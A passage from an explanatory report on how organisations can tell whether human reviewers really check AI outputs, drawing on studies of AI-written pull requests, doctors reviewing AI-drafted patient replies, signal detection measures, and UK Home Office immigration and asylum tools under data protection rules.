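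A maintainer who rejects code because it "looks AI-generated" is rejecting it for its apparent source, which is the opposite of deference. That may well be the actual reason for the decision. It is also relevant in a project that bans AI-written code, but elsewhere it isn't evidence of whether the code works.

### Changes closed without a reason

METR's maintainers had to fill in a form, but those who handle ordinary pull requests can close them without giving a reason. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, examined 92 rejected pull requests written with Claude Code and found no explanation for 59 of them (64.1%). Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, found none for 69.0% of rejected requests from five AI coding tools. The figure for human-written requests was nearly as high, at 62.4%.

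Maintainers gave reasons more often in other samples. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) left out requests that only bots had reviewed and found no visible reason for 33.1% of 353 rejections. Maintainers gave no reason for 439 (about a quarter) of Raskin and colleagues' slop requests, and two large projects accounted for 339 of those.

A rejection without explanation doesn't always mean that a maintainer disliked the code. Nakashima and colleagues describe people who opened a request and closed it themselves the same day, and one who only wanted to see how an AI tool would handle a task. Raskin and colleagues suggest that maintainers may be tired of poor submissions, have a policy of not replying to them, or have discussed them in private. Nearly half of the rejections that Peralta and colleagues could explain had causes such as duplication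 or inactivity rather than a failure by the AI tool.

When a reviewer hasn't given a reason, it is difficult to reconstruct one afterwards. Two researchers in Watanabe and colleagues' study chose the same category for only 68.5% of the rejections. In a student project, *Why do you fail me, Mr. Bot?*, Ahmed, Waheed and Souati had two small language models classify 7,646 failed requests, and the models agreed on 44.7%. Peralta and colleagues' annotators agreed much more often, but they chose from only three broad categories. This difficulty is another reason to ask reviewers when they make the decision.

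### Changes merged without a comment

Silent approvals are common too. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 AI-written pull requests, both merged and unmerged, in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. About 61% had no recorded review, another 23% had reviews only from AI tools, and the remaining 16% had some visible human review. The share that received a substantive human comment is smaller, because the researchers counted remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review after they couldn't reliably separate them from real criticism.

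Studies differ on whether AI-written code gets less attention than human-written code. In projects that had both kinds, Duma and colleagues found that people visibly took part in about 30% of requests of either kind. But Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, found that nobody else reviewed or commented on 79.0% of merged requests written by a person with an AI tool, against 19.8% of those written by people alone. The two teams chose their human-written requests and classified authors differently. Gao and colleagues also suspect that people use AI tools mainly for easy tasks, which would need less discussion. When reviewers do engage, AI-written code may take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review.

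Duma and colleagues warn that a maintainer may inspect a change without leaving a record. Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners makes this plausible. In it, 55.2% said that thinking through the critical cases themselves would be enough evidence to approve AI-written code, compared with 28.5% for human-written code. Such thinking leaves no record unless the reviewer writes down which cases she considered. Respondents also said they would block code if they still had doubts, 43.9% for AI-written code and 19.4% for human-written code.

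*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers stopped looking as closely, but they had no measure of the code's quality, so they couldn't rule out that it had improved and given reviewers less to comment on. A second check of a random sample of approved code would show how many faults get through, as it would for lease summaries approved without a reason.

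### Finding reviewers who reject too readily

Suppose 12 of every 100 lease summaries contain an error, and one reviewer rejects all 12 along with 44 of the 88 correct ones. She would get a perfect score on a test that used only planted errors. But her colleagues would have to recheck 56 summaries to find 12 errors, and might start to ignore her.

The letting agency could expose this by mixing in summaries that it knows to be correct. It would need a fair number of them, because a reviewer who wrongly rejects one correct summary in ten still has a 12% chance of accepting 20 in a row. It should also check correctness more strictly than METR could. Past approval isn't enough, so two experienced agents should first independently compare each summary with the lease.

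When a reviewer rejects one of these summaries, the agency should read her reason before counting the rejection against her. If she writes "The deposit is wrong, see clause 6", someone should check the lease, and if she is right, the agency has to remove the summary from the set and credit her with finding the error. If she writes "Too wordy", she may be right even though the summary is safe to send. If most of her rejections are like this, she may only need a form that lets her approve a summary and suggest an improvement.

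## Doctors who checked AI-drafted replies to patients

In more than 100 health systems, a language model drafts replies to patients' online messages. Doctors can ignore a draft or edit it, which often lets them approve and improve it in one step. They don't normally write a note about the decision. To find out whether a doctor checked a draft, a hospital has to look at her edits, the time she took, or how she handled drafts it knows to be wrong.

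### Four faulty drafts

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, published in April 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit AI-written draft replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the 18 drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. The right-hand column shows what a doctor would probably have had to do to notice each error.

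| Error in the draft | How a doctor could notice it |
|---|---|
| A misspelt medicine name | Read the draft closely |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Know or look up the current advice |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Compare the draft with the patient's message |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, dismissed as a stomach bug | Compare the draft with the patient's message |

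Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal properly with each error, according to a summary by epocrates, and only five noticed the ketoacidosis. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Between 35% and 45% of doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, and only one doctor corrected all four.

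In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors still said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. A hospital that relied on these opinions would have concluded that the system was working. But of the 20 doctors, 15 called the drafts safe and 19 had sent at least one error, so at least 14 had done both.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, a known cause of automation bias. But all 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have missed the same warning signs when writing their own replies.

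### What an edit shows

A hospital that counted every edited draft as checked could miss errors. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited and 11 to 13 edited it, but only five to seven fixed the error. So roughly half of the doctors who edited a faulty draft changed something else and left the error in.

The lack of an edit is also ambiguous, because a doctor may leave a correct draft unchanged whether they read all of it or none of it.

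Counting the changed words doesn't solve the problem, because a few words can matter more than several sentences. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a Dutch hospital. The draft advised a patient with norovirus to wait three weeks after the symptoms before sending a stool sample. The doctor's reply said four weeks, and added sympathy, good wishes and an invitation to ask questions. These additions account for many more of the new words than the change from three weeks to four.

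Measures of overlap can also disagree. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues compared drafts with the replies doctors sent, using two standard scores based on matching words. Doctors had started 529 replies from the draft. On one score, 302 of these matched the draft by less than 10%, but the same 302 had a median match of 58% on the other. Depending on the score it chose, the hospital could report that its doctors had discarded most of the wording in these drafts or kept over half of it.

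Even heavy editing doesn't show that a draft was wrong. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at an American health system, used nearly all of them to train models, and drew their test messages from the rest. The paper explains that the researchers could not try their models on live messages, so they had no real edits to count. Instead, software compared each AI draft with a clinician's own reply and estimated what the clinician would have had to add or delete. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* differs from the paper in describing the study as one of a portal that already uses AI.

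By this measure, drafts from the best models would have reduced clinicians' editing by 25–26%, while drafts written by another clinician would have reduced it by only 24%. Clinicians disagree, for instance, about whether to tell patients what to do if their symptoms get worse, because some think such advice burdens patients more than it helps them. A doctor who deletes this advice from a draft may be following her usual practice rather than correcting a mistake.

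Other differences between the drafts and the clinicians' replies matter more. One draft told a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea that her acid reflux medicine might require a change of diet, while the clinician asked whether she could be pregnant. A hospital that wants to learn from edits needs to separate changes like this from changes of style. A short code giving the reason for each edit would help, as it did with the rejected software.

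### Clicks and seconds

Logs of use and time are easier to collect than edits but harder to interpret. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) examined the records of 75 healthcare staff in New York over ten months. When the system showed them a draft, they clicked "Start with Draft" 19.4% of the time. Someone who didn't click may have read the draft and found a mistake, or may never have looked at it. In addition, 80% of the system's drafts were for messages that needed no answer or never got one. If the hospital counted every unused draft as a rejection, most of the rejections would have nothing to do with quality.

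Staff who started with a draft took a median of 331 seconds to respond, compared with 355 for those who wrote from scratch, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. But staff chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts for easier messages.

In the Dutch logs, doctors who went on to keep a substantial part of the draft spent a median of 53 seconds between opening the message and starting the reply, compared with 34 seconds for those who began with a blank page. The extra 19 seconds would be enough to read a typical draft of about 50 words, but would leave little time to check it against the patient's record. The doctors may have done some checking later, while editing. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues say their results imply safe use, but they measured use, wording and time, not whether the replies were correct.

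A similar study of 122 doctors in San Diego, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, found that access to drafts was associated with longer reading times but no change in the time spent replying. Doctors may have read for longer because they were checking more, or only because they had more text to read. Time logs are most useful when the times are very short, because a doctor who approves a 100-word draft two seconds after opening it can't have read it properly.

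### Catch rates and false alarms

Seeded errors are more informative than logs because the organisation knows which outputs are wrong. A reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of seeded errors she catches, or 100% minus her false acceptance rate. Her *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs she rejects. An organisation can measure it with items known to be correct, like METR's.

Psychologists combine the two rates using *signal detection theory*. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who watch for an AI system's mistakes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score job candidates who check an AI's work. According to the theory, every output makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree, and faulty outputs usually make her more suspicious than correct ones.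 She rejects an output when her suspicion passes a threshold.

*Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well she can tell faulty outputs from correct ones. *Bias*, written c, measures where she sets her threshold:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell good outputs from bad. A positive c means she leans towards accepting outputs, and a negative c means she leans towards rejecting them.

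Suppose a letting agency gives four reviewers the same 100 lease summaries, of which 20 contain a seeded error and 80 are correct.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Correct summaries rejected | Right verdicts | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 88% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 67% | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| C | 8 of 20 (40%) | 1 of 80 (1.25%) | 87% | 1.99 | 1.25 |
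| D | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 56% | 0 | 0.25 |

For reviewer A, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. Her d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and her c is −½ × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22.

A and C give the right verdict about equally often, but C lets 12 errors through and A only four. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns of the same problem in tests of AI assistants, where the assistant's design can change how much evidence people require without changing accuracy.

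C and D catch the same number of errors but need different help. C can tell good summaries from bad about as well as A can, so the agency might only need to ask her to object more readily. If D objected more readily, she would reject more correct summaries as well as more faulty ones. D needs training, more time or easier access to the lease.

D's catches may also be luck, because she rejects 40% of all summaries whether or not they are right. So the agency should count a catch only if her reason identifies the seeded error. Biro and colleagues avoided this problem by checking whether a doctor's edits removed the error.

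### How many errors are enough

Four errors are too few to estimate one reviewer's catch rate with any precision. For a reviewer who caught three-quarters of the errors, the table shows the range of plausible true catch rates (95% Wilson interval).

| Errors caught | Plausible true catch rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 30% to 95% |
| 15 of 20 | 53% to 89% |
| 30 of 40 | 60% to 86% |
| 75 of 100 | 66% to 82% |

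An agency needs about 70 errors per reviewer to bring the margin down to ten percentage points either way. Even then, the margin is valid only if all the errors are equally hard to find. If half are misspelt names and half are missing penalty clauses, the agency will know much less about how well a reviewer finds either kind.

The doctor who corrected all four drafts may have been unusually careful, but the perfect score is weak evidence of that. If each of the 20 doctors had a one in three chance of catching each error, any one of them would have had a 1 in 81 chance of catching all four, and there would have been a 22% chance that at least one doctor did. The average across the group is more reliable, but it covers only these four errors.

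The formula also fails when someone catches every error in a small test, because z(100%) is infinite. A common remedy is to add half a catch to the number caught and one to the number of errors, which turns four out of four into 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. The tester makes the same adjustment to the false alarms and can then calculate d′, but four errors still provide little information.

### Realism, cost and ethics

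A catch rate is useful only if reviewers treat seeded errors much as they treat real ones. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study knew that no patient would receive their replies, so they may have taken less care than usual, though some may have taken more because researchers were watching. Four of the 18 drafts were faulty, and if errors are rarer in practice, doctors may be even less alert to them.

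Doctors may also use drafts differently at work than in a simulation. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports one study of a live system in which doctors used only 2.6% of drafts with few or no edits. Doctors with the live system ignored most drafts altogether, so this figure is compatible with the much higher share of unedited drafts in the simulation. But a hospital can't estimate how many errors reach patients by multiplying Biro and colleagues' miss rate by its number of drafts.

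The errors themselves may be unrealistic too. A manager who plants errors may choose typing mistakes, while the model's own mistakes are fluent and plausible. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper about AI in software security, suggests a way to measure the difference:

ρ = miss rate on the model's own errors / miss rate on independently seeded errors

If a reviewer misses 20% of the seeded errors but 50% of the model's own, the ratio ρ is 2.5, and the test greatly overstates how well she catches the model's errors. A value near 1 means her test results are a fair guide to her everyday work. To measure ρ, someone has to recheck a sample of the outputs she approved. The agency can then reuse the real errors found in the recheck, with the names and addresses changed, as the next set of seeded errors.

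If a reviewer checks 20 summaries a day and one of them is seeded with an error, she will need 14 working weeks to see 70 errors, and will spend 5% of her time on work that no tenant needs. The developer may update the model before she finishes. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe regulators' wider dilemma of choosing between simple checklists that may not work and thorough tests that use a lot of resources. A small agency could save effort by pooling its reviewers' results and judging its procedure instead of each person.

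The greatest danger is that a seeded error reaches someone who relies on it. If Biro and colleagues had planted their errors in live messages, about two-thirds would have gone out uncorrected. Software could hold back every seeded reply after the doctor pressed "send", but the patient would then have to wait for a correction, which is unsafe for someone with a possible blood clot. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI in Patient Portal* argues for testing such systems in an isolated environment that can't endanger patients. The agency can avoid the danger by using closed tenancies, as it would for a swap test.

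Seeded errors also deceive reviewers, though less than a swap test does, because nobody misrepresents what the reviewers decided. As with swap tests, an employer can tell reviewers in advance that seeded errors will be used. Revealing each error soon after reviewers decide would be fairer than saving them all for an annual appraisal, and would also give reviewers the feedback that helped chatbot users resist wrong answers.

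### Override rates and error rates

Ghanem also proposes comparing a reviewer's *override rate*, the share of outputs she rejects or changes, with the machine's measured error rate. In his view, someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't really reviewing its output. The comparison takes little effort, because the agency can get the override rate from its existing records and estimate the error rate from a sample.

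If the model makes an error in 12 of every 100 summaries and a reviewer rejects only two, she has accepted at least ten faulty summaries, even if both rejections were right. The agency can conclude this without knowing which summaries were wrong, but it needs a reasonable number of summaries. If the error rate is 5%, a batch of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no errors, so a careful reviewer might rightly reject nothing.

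An override rate that matches the error rate is much less informative. With an error rate e, a catch rate H and a false alarm rate F:

override rate = e × H + (1 − e) × F

If 12% of summaries contain errors, a reviewer who rejects 12% at random will have an override rate that matches the error rate, but she will catch only 12% of the errors. Reviewer A, who catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct summaries, will override 18.4% of all summaries and look too strict. A low override rate can therefore indicate that errors are getting through, but no override rate can show that the reviewer is rejecting the right outputs.

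For drafted messages, the hospital also has to decide what counts as an override. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials almost always needed to edit drafts before sending them. If every edit counted, nearly all doctors would have a high override rate, including those who only added "Get well soon", so the hospital would have to count only edits that changed the medical content.

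### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Under Ghanem's framework, reviewers would also record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. An organisation would track how often they did so and how often they disagreed with the machine. The main evidence Ghanem cites for recording judgements first is an experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021).

Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a warning when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. They had to choose an answer before seeing the AI's, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The analysis covered 199 people.

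| | No AI | AI's answer shown immediately | Designs that encouraged thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answer immediately did far worse than people with no AI. People using the other designs made up nearly half of that gap, but still did much worse than people with no AI. Their accuracy across all the meals did not suffer. The 27% combines all three designs, so it doesn't show how much deciding first would achieve by itself. Another limitation is that participants were choosing ingredients for small payments.

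Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people made better decisions if they saw the AI's recommendation only after making their own. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* also reports that people who used an assistant designed around hypotheses instead of recommendations required about as much evidence as people with no AI. For doctors, the case for forming their own view first is still largely theoretical. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that they form hypotheses before consulting an AI, but presents the benefit as a proposal. Ghanem also treats the effect of order on reviewers as a hypothesis, which would be refuted if order made no measurable difference.

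A reviewer can record what a reply or summary should contain before reading it. A doctor could read the patient's message and enter "Possible ketoacidosis, needs to be seen today" before the draft appears. A lease reviewer could enter the rent, deposit and notice period from the lease, and the software could then show her the summary with any differences highlighted. If she entered a notice period of 30 days and the summary listed 60, she would have to explain the conflict or correct one of the figures.

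Recording facts from the lease before seeing the summary would also produce better evidence than an ordinary review note. The reviewer couldn't have copied an entry such as "30 days, clause 14.2" from the summary or invented it to defend a verdict on the summary, though she could still have got it from a chatbot given the lease. The main drawback is that the reviewer repeats part of the model's work, and a doctor who has already written down the main points may not need a draft at all. The agency could limit the procedure to the few facts that would cost a tenant money.

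### Whether better notes go with better checking

If reviewers who write grounded reasons also catch more errors, an organisation could learn something from their notes even when it hasn't rechecked the outputs. Biro and colleagues' experiment can't test this, because the doctors left edits, not reasons. Wen and colleagues had both verdicts and reasons, but didn't count how often each kind of reason accompanied a mistake.

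The medical journal experiment that Goldberg and colleagues cite comes closer, since editors gave better grades to peer reviewers who reported more of a manuscript's known flaws. But the editors graded the same reviews that reported those flaws, so they may have given good grades because the reviewers found them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer's comments on one manuscript predict how many flaws she finds in another.

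The agency could test this by measuring the two separately. It would calculate each reviewer's catch rate from summaries with planted errors, and have someone who didn't know the catch rates grade the reviewer's notes on other summaries. The grader would check whether the lease supported each reason.

The test would need many errors per reviewer as well as many reviewers. Suppose reviewers catch one in three errors on average, their catch rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the true correlation between catch rate and note quality is 0.5. With only four errors per reviewer, chance would affect the measured catch rates so much that the agency could expect a correlation of about 0.28, even if it graded the notes perfectly. With 40 errors each, it could expect about 0.45. An agency that ran the smaller test might wrongly conclude that the notes were hardly worth reading.

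## Home Office officials who needed a reason only to reject

An organisation learns less from review notes when reviewers write them for only some decisions. METR's maintainers gave a reason code only when they rejected a change. Officials at the Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for immigration, have worked under a similar rule when using Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that recommends which immigration action an official should consider next. IPIC is not a language model, and the Home Office describes it as a set of rules that involves no training on data. But a form that requires a reason for only one of two answers could have the same effect on people who review a language model's output.

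### Rules, recommendations and reasons

The *Decision notice* (2024) contains the Home Office's own description of IPIC. It is a freedom of information ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which also enforces data protection law. Each IPIC rule includes or excludes people who meet certain conditions, then produces a recommendation for those who remain. The Home Office keeps the details secret in case people use them to avoid enforcement. An invented example is a rule that selects people who have missed two reporting appointments and excludes anyone with an appeal pending. Managers can narrow the list, which IPIC sorts by priority. An official accepts the recommended action if it is appropriate and rejects it if not.

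Unlike a language model, a tool like this can't make up facts, but it can apply a sensible rule to a false record. Privacy International, a charity that campaigns against the misuse of data, says thousands of people have appeared in immigration records with the wrong name, photograph or status. An official who read only the recommendation would miss such an error.

Privacy International spent a year requesting information about IPIC before it received redacted manuals and training guides. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, these show that officials had to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. Officials also had more time to change a rejection than to change an acceptance.

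Explanations of rejections are useful to whoever maintains the rules, because they can reveal which rule went wrong. But the person whose case is being decided has more need of the missing explanations for acceptances, because an accepted recommendation may lead to their removal from the country, while a rejected one isn't carried out.

### How unequal effort moves the threshold

In this invented example, an official thinks a recommendation has probability p of being wrong, and she weighs the trouble each choice could cause her, measured in minutes. Wrongly accepting it would cause 30 minutes of trouble, wrongly rejecting it would cause 10, and explaining a rejection takes w minutes.

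expected cost of accepting = 30 × p

expected cost of rejecting = 10 × (1 − p) + w

Rejecting is the better choice for her when p is greater than (10 + w) / 40. If she doesn't have to explain either choice, w is 0 and she rejects once p passes 25%. If she has to spend ten minutes explaining a rejection, she accepts until p passes 50%. An official who sees a 40% chance of a mistake would therefore reject if neither choice needed an explanation, but accept on the same evidence if only rejections did. Requiring a ten-minute explanation for either choice would bring the threshold back to 25%, because both choices would then take the same extra time.

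The table applies these thresholds to 100 recommendations, assuming that the official's doubts are accurate.

| Chance that each is wrong | Recommendations | Wrong ones | Equal effort | Reason needed only to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 3 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 40% | 25 | 10 | Rejects | Accepts |
| 80% | 15 | 12 | Rejects | Rejects |

When accepting and rejecting take equal effort, she accepts three wrong recommendations and rejects 18 good ones. When only rejections need a reason, she accepts 13 wrong ones and rejects three good ones. In signal detection theory terms, the form makes her more likely to accept but doesn't change how well she can tell good recommendations from bad. That would be an improvement if rejecting a good recommendation did much more harm than accepting a wrong one, but accepting a wrong one can lead to a mistaken removal, which is hard to undo.

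Her file would then contain 15 explanations, all of rejections. An auditor who read them all would find 12 sound decisions and three mistakes, but nothing about the 13 people for whom she had wrongly approved an action.

The real effect could be smaller. According to the Home Office, accepting a recommendation doesn't carry it out, because staff still have to enter the action in the main casework system. If that took as long as explaining a rejection, the threshold in the example would return to 25%. The entry might also leave a record, though not necessarily a reason. Comparing officials' override rates with the share of recommendations that are wrong would give a first indication of whether officials accept too many wrong ones.

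### The complaint and the Home Office's account

On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which Home Office staff use to review whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS tags. The charity argued that human review was inadequate and that some decisions might be automated in practice, and asked the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools. Jeremy Bloom, a solicitor at Duncan Lewis, said that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations "without any reasons given", and that Home Office records contain little detail about its use. His account supports the charity's reading of the manuals, but he didn't say how many cases he had seen.

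The Home Office's statements come from the 2024 freedom of information case, before the complaint, so they don't answer it directly. The Home Office said that a member of staff considers each recommendation, that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones, and that staff have no targets for how many they accept or reject. It also said that IPIC only suggests which case to work on next and doesn't recommend whether to grant bail or on what conditions. Privacy International reads the training materials as showing that IPIC is used more widely, including for bail conditions. The ICO, which had seen the unredacted documents, accepted the Home Office's description. But it was deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret, and it did not examine how carefully officials checked recommendations.

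Both accounts of the checking could be true. An official may think hard about a recommendation and accept it without leaving any record of that thinking. Rejecting a recommendation takes extra work even without a target, but that doesn't prove that anyone accepted one to avoid the work. Because no reasons are on file for the acceptances, the Home Office has little evidence that the checks took place, and its critics can't show that officials skipped them.

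In May 2026, nine months after the complaint, Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* still gave no outcome.

### Summaries and policy searches for asylum caseworkers

Two other Home Office tools do use a language model, which *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) identifies as GPT-4o. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search answers a caseworker's questions by finding and summarising the Home Office's notes on conditions in the applicant's country. Caseworkers read either tool's output and then decide the claim. They have no button for accepting or rejecting the output, and their decision need not show how much they relied on it.

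The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports on pilots held between May and December 2024. Caseworkers given AI summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average than a comparison group. Those given the AI policy tool saved 37 minutes a case. These figures rely on caseworkers' own logs.

Technical specialists checked every summary before any caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The 23-minute figure excludes their time. Because of this screening, the pilot couldn't show whether caseworkers would have noticed the faults. The rejected summaries, paired with the transcripts of closed cases, would make good seeded errors for testing this.

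Even after this filtering, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which is probably six people, since only 26 answered the survey. Assessors upheld similar proportions of a sample of decisions made with and without summaries, but the evaluation doesn't give the sample size. None of the caseworkers interviewed thought that a summary had influenced their decision. Their answers are weak evidence that the summaries had no effect, because Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were just as sure that position had not influenced their choices.

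The summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers had left out references to keep the pilot simple. Anyone who doubted a sentence might have to search 50 pages to check it, and some caseworkers said this reduced the time they saved. The policy tool did better. For 82% of queries, users said it gave them enough information and references.

### What caseworkers have to check

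The summary tool went into general use on 27 April 2026. *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament the next day, stated that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim (Norris, 2026). Quality checks assess whether they considered every document submitted in support of the claim. Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers don't have to check the tools' outputs against the original material.

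These statements conflict less than they seem to, because a caseworker could read the whole transcript, as the minister requires, without comparing it with the summary line by line. She might still notice a serious mistake if she read the transcript carefully. But if she read the summary first, she might skim the passages it left out. The minister's rule also makes the 23 minutes saved harder to explain. Caseworkers told the evaluators that they used the summary as a refresher, so the saving may come from rereading less, or from reading the transcript less carefully.

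Norris had told Parliament two weeks earlier that the policy tool had no standard operating procedure, although caseworkers had received training on it. He added that staff could report problems to a dedicated inbox. Staff can report only the errors they notice, and most of the doctors who checked drafted replies to patients had missed a dangerous error and still trusted the system.

In March 2026, Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, published a legal opinion on both tools. According to EIN, an immigration law website, the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson wrote it. In Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), they argue that the law requires caseworkers to consider every relevant fact, and that a summary can omit some of them. If caseworkers relied on the summary instead of the transcript, they could base decisions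 on incomplete evidence or factual mistakes. The barristers want clear guidance against relying on the tools alone, technical measures that make caseworkers view the source, and an audit trail of each step in the decision.

They also conclude that it is probably unlawful not to tell applicants about the tools or show them the output. An applicant is well placed to notice that a summary has changed the date of an arrest or left out a threat. But Norris confirmed in April that the Home Office gives applicants no details of the tools it uses. The opinion makes a strong case for letting applicants check the output, but a campaigning organisation commissioned it, and no court has to follow it.

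The barristers relied on public information and assumed that the policy tool gave no references, but the Home Office's evaluation suggests that it did. Outsiders may not learn much more about the pilots soon, because the ICO's ruling of 8 June, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), let the Home Office withhold further information about how it evaluated them.

### The test of meaningful human involvement

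Under UK rules that took effect on 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the organisation has to tell the person about it, let them give their side, have a human review it on request and let them contest it. An organisation that can show meaningful involvement avoids these duties, so it has a reason to keep records that appear to show it, whether or not they are accurate.

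The ICO applied the test to recruitment in a report of 31 March 2026. The law firm A&O Shearman says in *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* that the regulator spoke to over 30 employers. Most thought their software only supported decisions, because a manager chose which candidates went through. In one of the ICO's case studies, software labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, despite her training.

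An employer can therefore overstate how well it checks automated outputs. The manager with the red candidates might well have claimed to check them significantly, as 67% of organisations that use AI did in a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). In the same survey, 84% said they checked automated outputs.

The ICO's guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), turns the test into five conditions for the person involved. The two right-hand columns below are inferences from those conditions, not part of the guidance.

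| Condition | Could a written reason show it? | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | Only if the note has a reliable time on it | A log showing that the review came before the action |
| Is able to influence the outcome | Not by itself | Past cases in which an objection changed what happened |
| Has the discretion and authority to alter the decision | No | Written procedures that give her this power |
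| Has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Rarely | Training records and results on seeded errors |
| Takes account of the relevant data and factors | Yes, if it cites facts that the output did not supply | The documents it cites |

The ICO expects people to apply these conditions every time they make a decision about someone, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or entering its data isn't enough either. The ICO also says organisations should keep a record of how the human was involved, but it doesn't explicitly ask for a written reason.

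The ICO describes the records of solely automated decisions more fully than those of decisions in which a human was supposedly involved, although rubber-stamping is easier to hide in the second kind. According to its *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), an automated system should produce an audit trail of the main decision points and the factors considered at each one. If the person affected asks for a human review, the organisation should also record how the reviewer carried it out.

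These conditions come from draft guidance, and the consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The guidance was apparently still not final on 13 November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". The ICO also has a legal duty to prepare a code of practice on the subject. The details could change, but the law already requires meaningful human involvement.

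### Applying the test to the Home Office tools

IPIC may fall outside these rules no matter how little its users check. In the ICO's draft, a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information. A shop's payment system that rejects a type of card the owner doesn't accept is applying the owner's rule, so it makes no decision. The Home Office could argue that IPIC does the same. Privacy International could reply that IPIC uses information about health, vulnerability and detention to choose and rank people for enforcement, which looks more like an evaluation than rejecting a card does.

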